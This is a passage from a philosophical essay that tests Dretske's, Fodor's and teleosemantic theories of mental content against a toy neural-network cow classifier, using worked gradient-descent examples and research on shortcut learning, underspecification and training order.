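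At the start, S is 0.5 for every image. On the 500 cow images, both detectors have activation 1, so the slope for each weight is −0.5. On the other 500, their activation is 0, so the slope is 0. The average slope is −0.25, so with step size r each weight rises by 0.25r. The bias stays at 0 on this first step because its slopes on the two halves of the collection cancel.

In this collection, the first step changes a unit's weight by r times the covariance between the unit's activation and the target, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. If a unit were active equally often in cow images and in the rest, its weight would not change. This is a clear case of what Dretske describes, because G gains its influence over S as a result of G's correlation with something else.

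Now suppose that grass gives G an activation of 2 instead of 1. Its average slope doubles to −0.5, and its weight rises by 0.5r. When G is active it multiplies this larger weight by a larger activation, so it adds 2 × 0.5r = r to the sum, against 0.25r from C. Grass now contributes four times as much as the cow's outline, and the ratio stays at four to one however long training lasts, because the two detectors are active on exactly the same images. With r = 1, five steps give these values:

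| Image | S after one step | S after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Empty meadow | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Cow on sand | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Neither cow nor grass | 0.50 | 0.36 |

If the program prints "cow" whenever S is above 0.5, it now prints "cow" for an empty meadow but not for a cow on a beach. Yet G carried no more information than C about anything in the training images. Training recruited both units because they correlated with the target, but G has more influence only because its activation is a larger number.

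A second peculiarity resembles what psychologists call blocking, in which an animal that has already learned that a tone predicts a shock learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone. Suppose the builders train the classifier on G alone until S is 0.98 for the cow images, and then connect C with a weight of 0. The average slope for C's weight is −0.01 instead of −0.25, so C is hardly recruited, although it indicates cows just as well as before. A unit's recruitment therefore depends on which other units were trained first as well as on what it indicates.

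Gradient descent can also strengthen a unit that fails Dretske's standard for indication. Suppose a unit has activation 1 in 60% of the cow images and 40% of the others. It doesn't indicate cows by his standard, since the probability of a cow given the unit's activity is only 0.6. But its covariance with the target is 0.05, so its weight rises by 0.05r at the first step. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's combination of reliable correlation and biological function doesn't produce representation. The weak unit illustrates one way the combination can fail, because learning can give a state a function even when the state indicates nothing relevant to that function.

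### Grass or cow?

Does G, which training recruited because it occurred with the label "cow", mean "grass" or "cow"? Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, raises the same question about the rat. He supposes that the experimenter closes a switch that turns on the light and also closes a second switch, which makes the lever deliver food. The rat's recruited state then indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed, that pressing the lever will produce Rat Chow, and that pressing it will produce food. Stich is willing to rule out remote conditions, such as the state of the city's power grid, but he sees no way to choose among the rest. The same problem arises in a more ordinary case. A dog called Fido hides in the basement when he hears his owner fumbling with the lock, because the owner fumbles and beats him when drunk. Fido's state might mean that there is a fumbling sound, that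 his owner is drunk, or that he will get a beating if he doesn't hide.

G might mean "cow", because training would have given it no weight if grass had not gone with the cow label. But it might instead mean "grass", because it responds to grass in any picture, and the training images merely happened to put cows on it. Most people would say that the rat's state means "light" rather than "food available", even though the light was useful only because food went with it. By the same reasoning, G means "grass", which seems the better answer. But G is then correct about the empty meadow, so any mistake must lie in S rather than in G, where we wanted it.

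However, Dretske's scheme gives S no content, because S plays the role of the rat's movement, and a lever press isn't true or false. We could extend the scheme by having S control something else, such as a gate that opens when S is above 0.5, and treating the gate's opening as the movement. But a programmer made that connection, and training never changed it. S would then have only the kind of function that a thermostat's metal strip has, which comes from its designers. The 1981 version does better here because it applies directly to any structure that learning has made sensitive to something. But as the test with sand and meadows showed, it doesn't make S mean "cow" either.

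It may not even be settled what G indicates. Stich points out that indication can depend on an animal's surroundings. He imagines birds living across a region where monarchs are found everywhere, but viceroys are common at one end and absent at the other. The birds' internal state indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, and monarchs or viceroys where viceroys are common. What it indicates must change somewhere in between, but Stich sees no principled way to say where. In the training images, G indicates cows as well as grass. If the builders had included 100 images of empty meadows, G would not have indicated cows. On a strict reading, a single such image would have had the same effect. But Dretske allows us to set aside possibilities that aren't relevant, and nothing in the network determines whether a single empty meadow is relevant.

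### Indicators that training makes

Dretske can say that the rat's brain state was recruited because of what it indicated, since it already indicated the light before the first piece of food arrived. The cow classifier's detectors also work from the start, but an ordinary network has to build its detectors during training, by passing slopes backwards through the layers (backpropagation).

Suppose a hidden unit's activation is initially 0.1 times the amount of green texture in the image, which is 1 in the cow images and 0 in the rest. Its outgoing weight starts at 0, so at the first step the slope of the loss with respect to its incoming weight is also 0, because changing a unit that has no effect on the output can't change the loss. With r = 1, the first step raises the outgoing weight to 0.025. The second step raises it again and also raises the incoming weight, from 0.1 to about 0.106.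 From then on, each weight makes the other grow faster, so the unit becomes a stronger detector of green texture partly because it already influences S, and gains influence partly because it is a stronger detector.

A defender of Dretske can describe gradient descent as recruitment in very small steps. A network normally starts with random weights, so some hidden units already correlate slightly with the target, and each step builds on whatever correlation there is. But in a larger network, a unit may respond to one thing after ten steps and another after a thousand. Its final influence on S then depends on correlations with many conditions, none of which explains the recruitment alone. The 1981 version, in which learning develops a new sensitivity, therefore describes backpropagation better than the 1988 version does. But it lacks the 1988 version's neat explanation of why the wiring is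 as it is, since the indicator and the wiring developed together.

Gradient descent also differs from the rat's learning in the role of reward. Food changes the rat's brain because rats need food, whereas a network has no need for its targets. If the builders swapped the targets, giving kitchens 1 and cows 0, the same procedure would run just as well and would push S down for cows. The target also stays the same whatever value S takes, so training on labelled images is closer to Pavlov's classical conditioning than to the rat's operant conditioning. This second difference matters little if Lockery and Stich are right that both kinds of conditioning can be recruitment.

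The network's lack of needs is a more serious problem, because needs might help determine content. If the bird's state exists because it saved the bird from a foul taste, then foul-tasting butterflies are central to explaining why the state exists. In the network's case, the target is central instead. If the labeller had typed "cow" for ten pictures of plywood cows, gradient descent would raise S for them exactly as it does for pictures of real cows. If the condition that explains recruitment is the one the updates respond to, then that condition is "this image has a target of 1", and cows enter the explanation only through the person who typed the labels.

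The connections in a rat's brain don't respond directly to its needs either. Rats will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but gives them no energy, so the immediate signal for learning is something like a taste. Taste can stand for nourishment in the explanation because evolution made sweet things attractive to animals whose food was often sweet. For the classifier, the builders' intentions, rather than evolution, link a target of 1 to a cow.

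### Indicators or relays?

Even if all these details could be fixed, recruitment might not amount to representation. The philosopher William Ramsey makes this objection in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). He accepts that a system can recruit a state because the state reliably depends on some condition, but this may only make the state a causal relay, something that passes an effect along. The firing pin of a gun moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement sets off the cartridge. Gunmakers put it there because it responds to the trigger, yet nobody would say that it represents the trigger as pulled. G seems to work in much the same way. Grass in the picture raises G, G raises S, and the weight determines by how much. Once we know this, saying that G represents grass seems to add nothing.

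One reply is that a relay can malfunction. If a worn pin slips and the gun fires by itself, the pin has done what it should do only when someone pulls the trigger. Dretske could say that misrepresentation is this kind of malfunction in a state whose function is to indicate. This reply applies equally to the pin and to G, however, so anyone who finds it absurd that a worn pin makes a false report about a trigger will want to know how G differs. Dretske would point to learning, since a gunmaker designed the pin and nobody designed the rat's wiring. But this difference concerns where a function comes from, and Ramsey's question is whether the function is to represent.

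Another reply is that Ramsey's objection also applies to the cases he accepts as representations. He accepts a state as a representation when it works like part of a map, so that relations among the parts of the map match relations among the things mapped, and the system uses the match. Alex Morgan argued in *Representations Gone Mental* (2014) that indicators differ less from maps than Ramsey supposes, because states that respond reliably to conditions can also form a map of them. For example, a thermometer's possible readings are ordered as temperatures are. If Morgan is right, Ramsey can't reject indicators and accept maps merely by putting them in different classes. But this helps Dretske only if such simple maps are representations, and Morgan doubts that they are enough for mental representation.

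Dretske's best answer is that the history of recruitment explains something that the present wiring does not. Lockery and Stich give the example of identical twin rats, one of which presses the lever when the light goes on while the other does nothing. A full description of both nervous systems would show how they differ, but to explain why they differ we need to know what each rat's states indicated during its training. Similarly, two classifiers that began with identical weights may give opposite outputs for an empty meadow because one learned from cows in fields and the other from cows on beaches. This makes indication useful in explaining behaviour, but it doesn't yet show that error is useful too, since we can describe both histories in terms of correlations without calling any output false. Lockery and Stich left it open whether misrepresentation helps explain what animals do, and said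 they wouldn't be disappointed if it didn't.

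## When several features fit the training data equally well

Dretske (1981) explains error by saying that a state gets its content during training and can be mistaken only afterwards. Fodor calls this "ingenious but hopeless" in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984), and he repeats his reasons in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He objects that there is no principled point at which learning ends, and that Dretske overlooks how the learner would have responded to training examples she never saw. We can examine both objections in neural networks, because their builders know when training stopped and can repeat it with different pictures.

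### Where learning stops

According to Fodor, there is no moment at which a learner's use of a symbol stops being practice and begins to count. A rough or idealised boundary isn't enough, because the difference between truth and falsity is supposed to depend on it.

In the version of the cow classifier where grass gives G an activation of 2, S after one step at rate 1 is 0.73 for an empty meadow and 0.56 for a cow on sand. With a threshold of 0.5, the program prints "cow" for both. It is also right about all 1,000 training images, so the builders could reasonably stop there. After step five, it is still right about all 1,000 but no longer prints "cow" for a cow on sand. The builders can say at which step they stopped, but the training images give no reason to choose one over the other.

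Builders can also start training again. Suppose they freeze the classifier on Monday, a horse makes S high on Tuesday, and on Friday they add labelled horses to the training data and resume. If the learning period ended on Monday, S had its content by Tuesday and the horse may have caused an error. If the period continued past Friday, S had no settled content on Tuesday, so the output could not have been an error. Whether Tuesday's output was an error would then depend on what the builders did three days later. Two copies of the classifier could have the same weights and the same past on Tuesday and still differ in this respect, because the builders later retrained only one of them.

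A defender of Dretske could drop the fixed end to the learning period and let content depend on the training so far. At each step, S would mean whatever the earlier steps had made it mean, and a new image could produce an error before the next update. I think this version suits networks better because it allows errors during training as well as after it.

However, it abandons Dretske's idea of a protected period in which the state is a perfect indicator. Cummins doubts that such periods exist in *Covariance III*, the chapter after *Covariance II*. Learners seem to get good at identifying things without ever becoming perfect, so if only perfect performance counts as learning, nobody may ever have learned anything.

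Fodor adds that the learning period covers only learned states, so information that a creature has from birth could never be false. The cow classifier has the same problem, because its detector C responds to cow outlines from the start. If a plywood cow sets off C, we can't call C's response false under Dretske's 1981 account, though we might be able to call S's response false.

### Lessons that never took place

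Fodor's main objection starts from perfect training, in which S goes high for cows and nothing else. After training ends, a horse at dusk makes S high, and Dretske wants to say that S is now false. But the horse would presumably have made S high during training too, and Fodor points out that we can stipulate that it would. If we include the cases that could have come up in training, the condition that training tied to S was "cow or horse". A horse satisfies that condition, so S is true.

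The word "presumably" is unnecessary for a frozen network. Its weights don't change between the last update and the release, so a picture gets the same value of S just before training ends as it does afterward. After one step of training, S is above 0.5 for exactly the pictures that contain a cow or grass, so by Fodor's reasoning it means "cow or grass". After five steps, S is above 0.5 for exactly the pictures that contain grass, so by the same reasoning it means "grass". The high value for an empty meadow is therefore not an error at either point.

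The argument still lets Dretske account for errors caused by a malfunction. If a faulty memory chip alters a weight after release, S may begin to respond to pictures that would have left it low during training, and Dretske can call those responses false. But this helps him little, because people also make errors when nothing is wrong with their brains, as when someone mistakes a horse for a cow at dusk.

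Dretske can't easily reply that only the actual lessons count, because, as Fodor observes, he lets other cases count in his own example about water. Philosophers use "XYZ" for an imaginary liquid that seems just like water but is chemically different. Suppose a planet has both liquids, and someone there learns the concept of water from samples of XYZ alone. Dretske says that when she believes something is water, she believes that it is H₂O or XYZ. Her lessons included no H₂O, so H₂O can be part of the content of her belief only because she would have responded to it.

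Roche and Sober nevertheless think that Dretske anticipated the disjunction problem and that his theory escapes Fodor's objection. One defense of the theory relies on his idea that a signal carries information relative to fixed background conditions. If there were no horses at the training site, a high S did carry the information that a cow was present, regardless of how S would have responded to a horse.

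For a network, this makes content depend on where the builders got their pictures. Suppose they picked 1,000 at random from a huge photo library in which one picture in 1,000 shows an empty meadow. The chance of picking no empty meadows is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the collection in the example could easily have come from such a library. An empty meadow was then a real possibility, so a high S never carried the information that there was a cow. A library with no empty meadows could also have supplied the same 1,000 pictures and produced the same weights, but then a high S would have carried that information. I find it hard to believe that S could mean different things in the two cases because of pictures the builders never used.

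### Retraining with other pictures

Fodor also considers a better answer on Dretske's behalf. If the horse had appeared during training, the teacher would have corrected the response, but she would not have corrected a response to a cow. Perhaps S means "cow" because of what she would have corrected. Fodor says that Dretske can't use this answer, because his theory was that correlations fix content. Fodor can't accept it either, because what the teacher would have corrected depends on what she intended to reward. An intention is already about something, so the theory would explain the content of one state by relying on the content of another.

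With a network, builders can actually carry out the experiment that Fodor only imagines. They go back to the starting weights, add the missing pictures and train again. But every new picture needs a target. Suppose they add 100 cows on sand and 100 empty meadows. There are four ways of labelling the two groups:

| Target for cow on sand | Target for empty meadow | S ends above 0.5 for |
|---|---|---|
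| 1 | 0 | Any cow |
| 0 | 1 | Any grass |
| 0 | 0 | Cow and grass together |
| 1 | 1 | Cow or grass |

For each labelling, some setting of the two weights and the bias puts S on the right side of 0.5 for every picture, and gradient descent reaches such a setting if it runs long enough. After a single step with the labels in the first row, S for an empty meadow has fallen only from 0.73 to 0.66, which is still above 0.5.

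These four results are the four candidates that tied on the original images. So what would have happened if meadows had appeared in training depends on how many there were, how long training lasted and, above all, how they were labeled.

The original training can't determine the correct label for a picture outside the training set. One builder might want a program that finds cows, and another might want one that finds pasture. Both would give the 1,000 original pictures the same labels, and from the same starting weights they would get identical networks. Their corrections would differ only on pictures they never showed the network. If those corrections fix the content of the internal state S, then S means "cow" in the first builder's network and "grass" in the second's, although the two cases differ only in what the builders intended.

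Even when an automatic rule can judge new cases without asking anybody, a system trained with it can learn a different feature that fits the training data equally well. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reward to train programs to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the player earns the reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved it, the trained program often ran past it to the end, still getting over the obstacles competently. This failure became less common when they included some training levels with the coin in other places.

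The reward rule in CoinRun is code that also applies to levels the program never played, so there is a fact about what this "teacher" would have rewarded there. But a rule that rewarded the player for reaching the end of the level, rather than for getting the coin, would have given rewards at practically the same moments in training. The difference between the two rules had practically no effect on the weights, and it is hard to see how that difference could give an internal state its content without affecting the state.

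### Which feature a network takes up

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona showed that image classifiers recognised cows in alpine pastures but missed them on beaches. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues discussed many similar failures in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They use "shortcut" to mean a rule that does well on the usual test images but fails under harder conditions.

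Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built artificial images for *What shapes feature representations?* because it is difficult to tell exactly how well each feature in a photograph predicts the label. They could make two features, such as an object's shape and its colour, predict the label equally well. The trained networks tended to represent one of them more strongly, usually the one that a linear probe could already read more easily before training. In some cases an easy feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better. Similarly, the cow classifier favours grass because G has the larger activation.

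In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2024), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguished how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract and use it. They found that even networks with one hidden layer could rely too heavily on the easier feature when the other was the better predictor. This is awkward for the view that training selects the most informative state and that the state's content comes from the information it carries, because gradient descent is also influenced by how easy a feature is to use, which has nothing to do with what a state is about.

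A feature's prominence in the activations is also an unreliable guide to their content. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features at once and to use all of them. Simple features and those learned early accounted for more of the variation in a network's activations than complex or late ones, although the network had learned them all equally well. A researcher who took the most prominent feature to be the content would often pick out the one that was easiest to learn.

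Chance can also decide which feature a model learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used to start and run training. The models did about equally well on ordinary tests but behaved differently under conditions those tests didn't cover. If S means whatever it would respond to, its meaning could therefore depend on those random numbers.

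### Traces of earlier lessons

The order in which a network sees its training data may also make a lasting difference. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained 20 pairs of small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair had identical initial weights. One trained on the digits 0 to 4 for ten passes through the data and then on 5 to 9 for another ten, while the other started with 5 to 9. Both then trained on all ten digits for 10,000 updates, with the same images in the same order.

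Mutlu counted a pair as matched if, at some checkpoint in this shared phase, both networks classified at least 97% of the test images correctly and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen pairs qualified. To compare their internal states, Mutlu measured linear CKA at two layers and subtracted the average from 1, so that 0 means perfect agreement. The matched pairs averaged 0.139 (95% interval 0.127 to 0.153). In a separate run with five pairs, the difference was 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.190 after 50,000. It was not shrinking, but five pairs are too few to show that it was growing.

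Networks also came to differ internally when the digits were not split into two sets. In another experiment, both networks in a pair saw all ten digits from the beginning, but one learned them upright and then turned by 90 degrees, while the other learned them in the opposite order. The two networks in each of the five pairs matched in accuracy, but their internal difference averaged 0.162. The units may be partly responsible, because they output zero for any negative sum and so can stop learning. When Mutlu changed the units to pass on a small part of each negative sum, the average difference after 50,000 updates fell from 0.155 to 0.115. It fell in all five pairs, but the usual statistical tests did not rule out chance.

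The two networks in each pair held much the same information about the digits but arranged it differently. When Mutlu fitted new linear probes to the frozen activations, the probes' accuracy differed between the two networks by only 0.09 percentage points on average with 500 labelled examples per digit, and by 0.58 points with 50.

The networks' behaviour had not fully converged either, as matched pairs still gave different answers on about 3% of images. After 10,000 shared updates, the two networks had similar average error rates, about 1.4% and 1.5%, but disagreed on 2.7% of images. If these figures cover the same test images, nearly nine in ten of each network's mistakes were on images that its partner got right.

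Mutlu acknowledges that the networks are small, the task is easy, and no single measure of similarity captures everything about a network's internal states. The study also reports no control pairs that learned the digits in the same order but saw the images in a different shuffle, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the order of the tasks and how much would follow from any early disturbance.

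Even so, the experiment bears on Fodor's first objection. One network in each pair was trained on the digit 3 in its first phase, then went ten passes without it, then was trained on it again. Its output for 3 seems to have had two learning periods, or one long period with a gap. The two networks' outputs for 3 have the same relevant history if only the shared phase fixes content, but different histories if the earlier phases also count. The lasting internal difference shows that the early phases left a mark, but a mark that an event leaves on a state is not necessarily part of what the state means.

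### From dispositions to content

All these experiments tell us about dispositions, meaning what a network would do if it received a certain input. The disputed case for the cow classifier is still the empty meadow, for which S is 0.73 after one step. We know everything there is to know about the network's dispositions, and the verdict still depends on what we think fixes content:

| What fixes content | Content of S above 0.5 | Verdict on the empty meadow |
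|---|---|---|
| Correlations in the 1,000 training images | Four candidates tie | None |
| Whatever would have raised S above 0.5 at the end of training | Cow or grass | Correct |
| What the builder would have corrected | Cow, if she wanted cows | Error |
| Dretske's recruitment (1988) | None, though G may mean "grass" | G is correct |

To infer content from dispositions, we need a further premise about which of the things S responds to is the one it is supposed to respond to. Fodor shows why we can't get this premise from the dispositions themselves. The diameter of a coin in his pocket depends on both the air temperature and his body temperature. If we hold either one fixed, the diameter varies with the other. So we have no reason to say that the coin represents one of them and that the other is only a background condition.

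S is in the same position. Adding a cow raises S from 0.50 to 0.56 without grass and from 0.73 to 0.78 with grass. Adding grass raises S from 0.50 to 0.73 without a cow and from 0.56 to 0.78 with one. We could say that S indicates cows and grass interferes with it, or that S indicates grass and cows interfere with it. The larger effect of grass doesn't settle the question, because an instrument can be more sensitive to a disturbance than to the thing it measures. A cheap bathroom scale, for example, may be more sensitive to the slope of the floor than to weight.

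A thermometer also responds to more than one thing, but we know which one matters because people make thermometers to measure temperature. Fodor found it unnerving that the clearest examples in this literature are instruments, since an instrument is for something only because somebody intended it to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar pattern across causal theories. Philosophers have not agreed on how to separate the causes that fix content from the others, and in trying to do so they repeatedly risk relying on semantic notions without acknowledging it.

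Adding that S tracks cows under its training conditions doesn't help, because Fodor's objection to normal conditions applies to those too. His example is the rings in a tree stump, which normally match the tree's age. If wood-boring insects produce something like an extra ring, that ring doesn't necessarily give the wrong age. It could be a sign of insects or no sign at all. To say that it gives the wrong age, we would need a reason to think that abnormal rings represent the same thing as normal ones.

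In 1984 Fodor thought that an explanation of error would have to appeal to natural functions, which no one intended, such as those biologists attribute to hearts. If normal and abnormal states have the same natural function, they can have the same content, and the abnormal ones can be false. By 1987 he was looking for a way to explain error without functions.

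## Whether gradient descent gives internal states functions

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping, not by thumping, so pumping helps explain why animals still have hearts. Philosophers call pumping the heart's selected function, which means something that items of a kind did in the past that explains why items of that kind exist or persist. These are the natural functions Fodor had in mind in 1984. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did.

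Teleosemantics is the family of theories that explain content by functions. It includes Dretske's account from 1986 onwards, and the other theories explain error in much the same way, as a failure to perform a function. Such errors can even outnumber successes. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, discusses vervet monkeys, which look up when they hear another monkey's eagle call. He supposes, without claiming this of real vervets, that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of these calls. Looking up at a cloud wastes a little effort, whereas missing an eagle can be fatal, so a signal with many false alarms can still be useful. All its benefits come from the times when there is an eagle, so the call means "eagle" and is usually false. If the content were the strongest correlate, the call could not mean "eagle" and usually be false.

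### The frog and the fly

A frog darts its tongue at small, dark things that move past it. These are usually flies, and the frog gets fed. The leading theories disagree about whether the frog's brain state is false when an experimenter flicks a pellet past and the frog snaps at it.

Ruth Millikan starts from how the animal uses the state. In her account, a producer makes each representation and a consumer uses it to guide what the system does next. The frog's visual system is the producer, and the mechanism that darts the tongue is the consumer, whose function is to get food. To find the content, we look at the past occasions on which tongue-darting helped frogs with this mechanism survive, and ask what the state had to correspond to for the mechanism to succeed in its usual way. It had to correspond to food, so the state means that there is frog food at that place and time, and it is false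 when the pellet triggers it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the state need never have guaranteed food, because the two only had to occur together often enough for frogs to benefit. A unit that is active in 60% of cow images and 40% of other images fails Dretske's standard of certainty but might pass Millikan's.

Karen Neander bases the state's meaning on the system that produces it. On her account, the state represents the things that selection favoured the frog's visual system for responding to. Neither frogs nor their ancestors could see whether an object is nutritious, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had, so the state means that something small, dark and moving is there. The pellet fits that description, so the frog has made no mistake. Frogs can still misrepresent, and some with damage to the thalamus, a brain region, will snap at an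 experimenter's hand or their own limbs.

Neander also has an answer to the distality problem. The frog's eye responds to both the fly and the light from it, but selection favoured the response to the light because it was a means of responding to the fly, not the other way round. Critics dispute whether this fits with the rest of her theory.

Nicholas Shea's account sets two requirements for an outcome. The system must produce it in response to different inputs and in varied surroundings, and some process must have stabilised it. That process can be natural selection, learning, or the outcome's contribution to the system's survival, and Shea also accepts design by people in place of these. An internal state then represents a condition if the system uses the state's relation to that condition to produce the outcome. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails the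 first requirement, but one that also closes them when the light changes just meets it. For the frog, the stabilised outcome is catching food, so Shea's account gives the frog's internal state a content close to the one Millikan gives it.

| Theory | What fixes the content | What the frog's state means | Verdict on the pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | What the state had to match for its consumer to succeed | Frog food is there | Error |
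| Neander | What selection favoured the visual system for responding to | Something small, dark and moving is there | No error |
| Shea | The relation that the system exploits to produce a stabilised outcome | Something close to "frog food is there" | Error |

Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show what is odd about Millikan's answer. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red, along with a liking for it. Each dawn, these kimu climb a hill to look at something red, such as the sunrise, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at that hour. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state means "no snorf here", but these kimu would run towards a red flag planted among the snorf. Pietroski thinks the state obviously means "red", and Neander's theory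 gives the same result. Papineau replies that this seems obvious only because we imagine the kimu with an all-purpose sense of sight like ours. He thinks "no snorf here" is a reasonable reading if the state only ever leads its owner away from predators.

Unit G, the grass detector in the cow classifier, is similar to the kimu's state. It responds to grass, and it helped lower the loss only because images with grass had a target of 1. On Neander's approach, G would represent grass. On Millikan's approach, G would represent cows, because the output unit is G's consumer and it succeeded when the target was 1, which in training meant that the image contained a cow. We could not settle earlier whether G means "grass" or "cow", and teleosemantics alone doesn't settle it either, since its two main versions give different answers.

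### Properties that always occur together

In 1990 Fodor argued that selection can't separate two properties that always go together. Suppose that in a frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark, moving things, and nothing else is. Snapping at flies then did the frog exactly as much good as snapping at small, dark, moving things. We can describe the function either way, and if content depends on which description we choose, it depends on an interpreter.

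Millikan and Neander reply that a function depends on which property explains success, and that one property can explain it when another that always accompanies it does not. Food explains why the frog survived, while darkness explains why its eye responded, so these replies support different contents. Other philosophers have therefore looked for a compromise. Nicholas Agar suggests "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez favours "fly", because being a fly explains why the other properties occur together. Karl Bergman accepts that the frog's state has no single exact content, and compares this to ordinary vagueness.

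Papineau also asks why the frog's state does not mean "stomach filler", since catching a fly helps the frog only if the fly reaches its stomach, which helps only if the fly yields nutrients, and so on until the frog reproduces. He answers that each part of an animal has its own function. The heart performs its function by pumping, even if oxygen fails to circulate because the lungs have failed. Likewise, the prey-catching system performs its function by catching the insect, whatever happens in the stomach, so the state means that there is a flying insect there.

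Fodor's assumption is true of the cow classifier's training images. Neander's reply doesn't help with the output state S, because the frog's eye is sensitive to only one of the two properties, whereas S is sensitive to both, through C and through G.

Millikan's reply can separate them. The loss fell because S came to match the target, and the target was 1 because the labeller saw a cow. But this brings back the problem of the two builders, whose identical networks would differ in content only because one wanted to detect cows and the other pasture. A defender could say that the labeller is only a causal link between cows and 1s, as nutrition is between flies and healthy frogs, and that nobody has to interpret S. But if she matters because of what she meant by the label, S gets its content from her.

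### One set of weights

These theories can apply to a network only if training works something like selection. Selection requires variants that differ in success and a process that retains or multiplies the more successful ones. Gradient descent has one set of weights, which it overwrites at every step. It doesn't reject a classifier with a slightly smaller weight from G, because it never builds one.

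Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training gives functions to configurations of weights. In their view, a configuration gets its function from its role in lowering the loss, much as a biological trait gets its function from its role in survival. They acknowledge what they call a crucial difference from natural selection, which is that mutations are random while training changes weights in the direction of lower loss. They dismiss this difference, arguing that both processes create a clear goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

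They are probably right that functions don't depend on variation being random. If mutations tended to be useful, selection among the resulting animals could still give their organs functions. But gradient descent also differs from natural selection in having no competing configurations, which is a more serious difference that their argument does not address. They write that configurations that reduce error "are more likely to be retained", which describes a population better than it describes gradient descent, where each step replaces the current configuration whether it is good or bad. Optimisation is also not enough by itself to give a state a function. A marble rolling into a bowl follows a slope downwards too, but it has not malfunctioned if it sticks halfway.

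A better argument is that a weight, unlike the marble's position, belongs to a system of parts and has the size it does partly because of its effect on the other parts. The slope for G's weight depends on how much that weight affects S. But this effect is at first only possible. When the weight starts at 0, G has no influence on S, and the first step raises the weight because a larger one would have lowered the loss, whereas hearts exist because earlier hearts actually pumped.

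Once the weight does have an effect, its success slows its growth, whereas an animal that does well leaves more copies. In the sigmoid version of the classifier where both detectors have activation 1, one step at rate 1 raises S for a cow on grass from 0.5 to 0.62. The average slope shrinks from −0.25 to −0.19, so the next increase is smaller.

### Selection that follows the gradient

A result from evolutionary theory brings the two processes much closer together. Suppose that a population of classifiers differ only in w, the weight from G, which has mean m and variance v. Each classifier leaves exact copies in proportion to its fitness W, which depends on w. The mean of w in the next generation is an average in which fitter classifiers count for more, so

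change in mean = covariance of w and W ÷ average W

If the population is clustered tightly around m, the graph of W against w is nearly a straight line across it. The covariance is then about v times the slope of W at m, and the average fitness is about W(m). This gives

change in mean ≈ v × slope of W ÷ W = v × slope of log W

In the 1970s, the biologist Russell Lande derived a rule for traits such as body size in which the change in the mean equals the variance v times the slope of log W, where W is fitness. If a classifier's fitness is e^(−loss), then log W is −loss, and the mean changes by −v times the slope of the loss. This is the gradient descent rule with the variance as the step size.

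Suppose all the other weights are 0, and w is 0.1 in half the population and −0.1 in the other half. The average loss over the 1,000 images is 0.669 for the first half and 0.719 for the second, so the first half leave about 1.05 times as many copies. They make up 51.25% of the next generation, so the mean weight rises from 0 to 0.0025. One step of gradient descent from 0, with a step size equal to the variance of w (0.01), also gives 0.0025.

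This supports Goldstein and Levinstein on the point about randomness, since the average of a randomly varying population moves downhill too. But only the average matches gradient descent. No classifier in this population has a weight of 0.0025, and 48.75% of the new generation still have −0.1. The classifiers with 0.1 became more common because they did better than others, whereas gradient descent reached 0.0025 with a single classifier. With several weights, even the average matches only if the population varies equally and independently in each of them.

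Builders can also train a network by testing actual variants of it. They could estimate the slope of the loss by raising G's weight from 0 to 0.001, finding that the loss falls from 0.69315 to 0.69290, and setting the weight back to 0. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes training roughly this way, as making small changes and checking whether they improve the score. Backpropagation uses calculus to compute the same slope without changing the weight.

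In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used evolution strategies to train networks to play Atari games. At every step, this method makes many variants of the network by adding small random changes to its weights, and scores each variant. It then moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well and discards the variants. With enough variants and small enough changes, the weights move in nearly the same direction as the gradient.

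If functions require variants that actually existed, S might have a function in a network trained with evolution strategies and none in a network trained by backpropagation, even if the two had the same weights. Some philosophers would accept this, just as they accept that a perfect copy of a person, formed by accident, would have no thoughts. But unlike the copy, both networks have a history, and the same images, targets and loss explain both sets of weights. The only difference is that the computer running evolution strategies briefly stored some variants and then discarded them, which seems too small a difference to determine whether a state can be false.

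Ordinary training often ends with selection among several networks. Builders may train 20 networks from different random starting weights and release the one that does best on new images. This choice can explain why the released network has a feature that some of the others lacked. But if all 20 rely mainly on grass, the choice doesn't explain why the released one does, so it can't give that reliance a function.

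### Retention and stabilisation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Garson has proposed a looser idea of selection in which items need not copy themselves, as long as some last longer than others because of what they do. On this view, connections in a growing brain could acquire functions if useful ones survive and useless ones disappear.

On this view, the variants could be the connections within a single network. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it removes 1% each time, a weight from a unit unrelated to the target falls to 37% of its starting value after 100 steps and to less than 1% after 500. G's weight lasts because the updates from the loss keep restoring it. Biologists describe a similar process called maintenance selection, which preserves a trait by removing harmful mutations as they arise.

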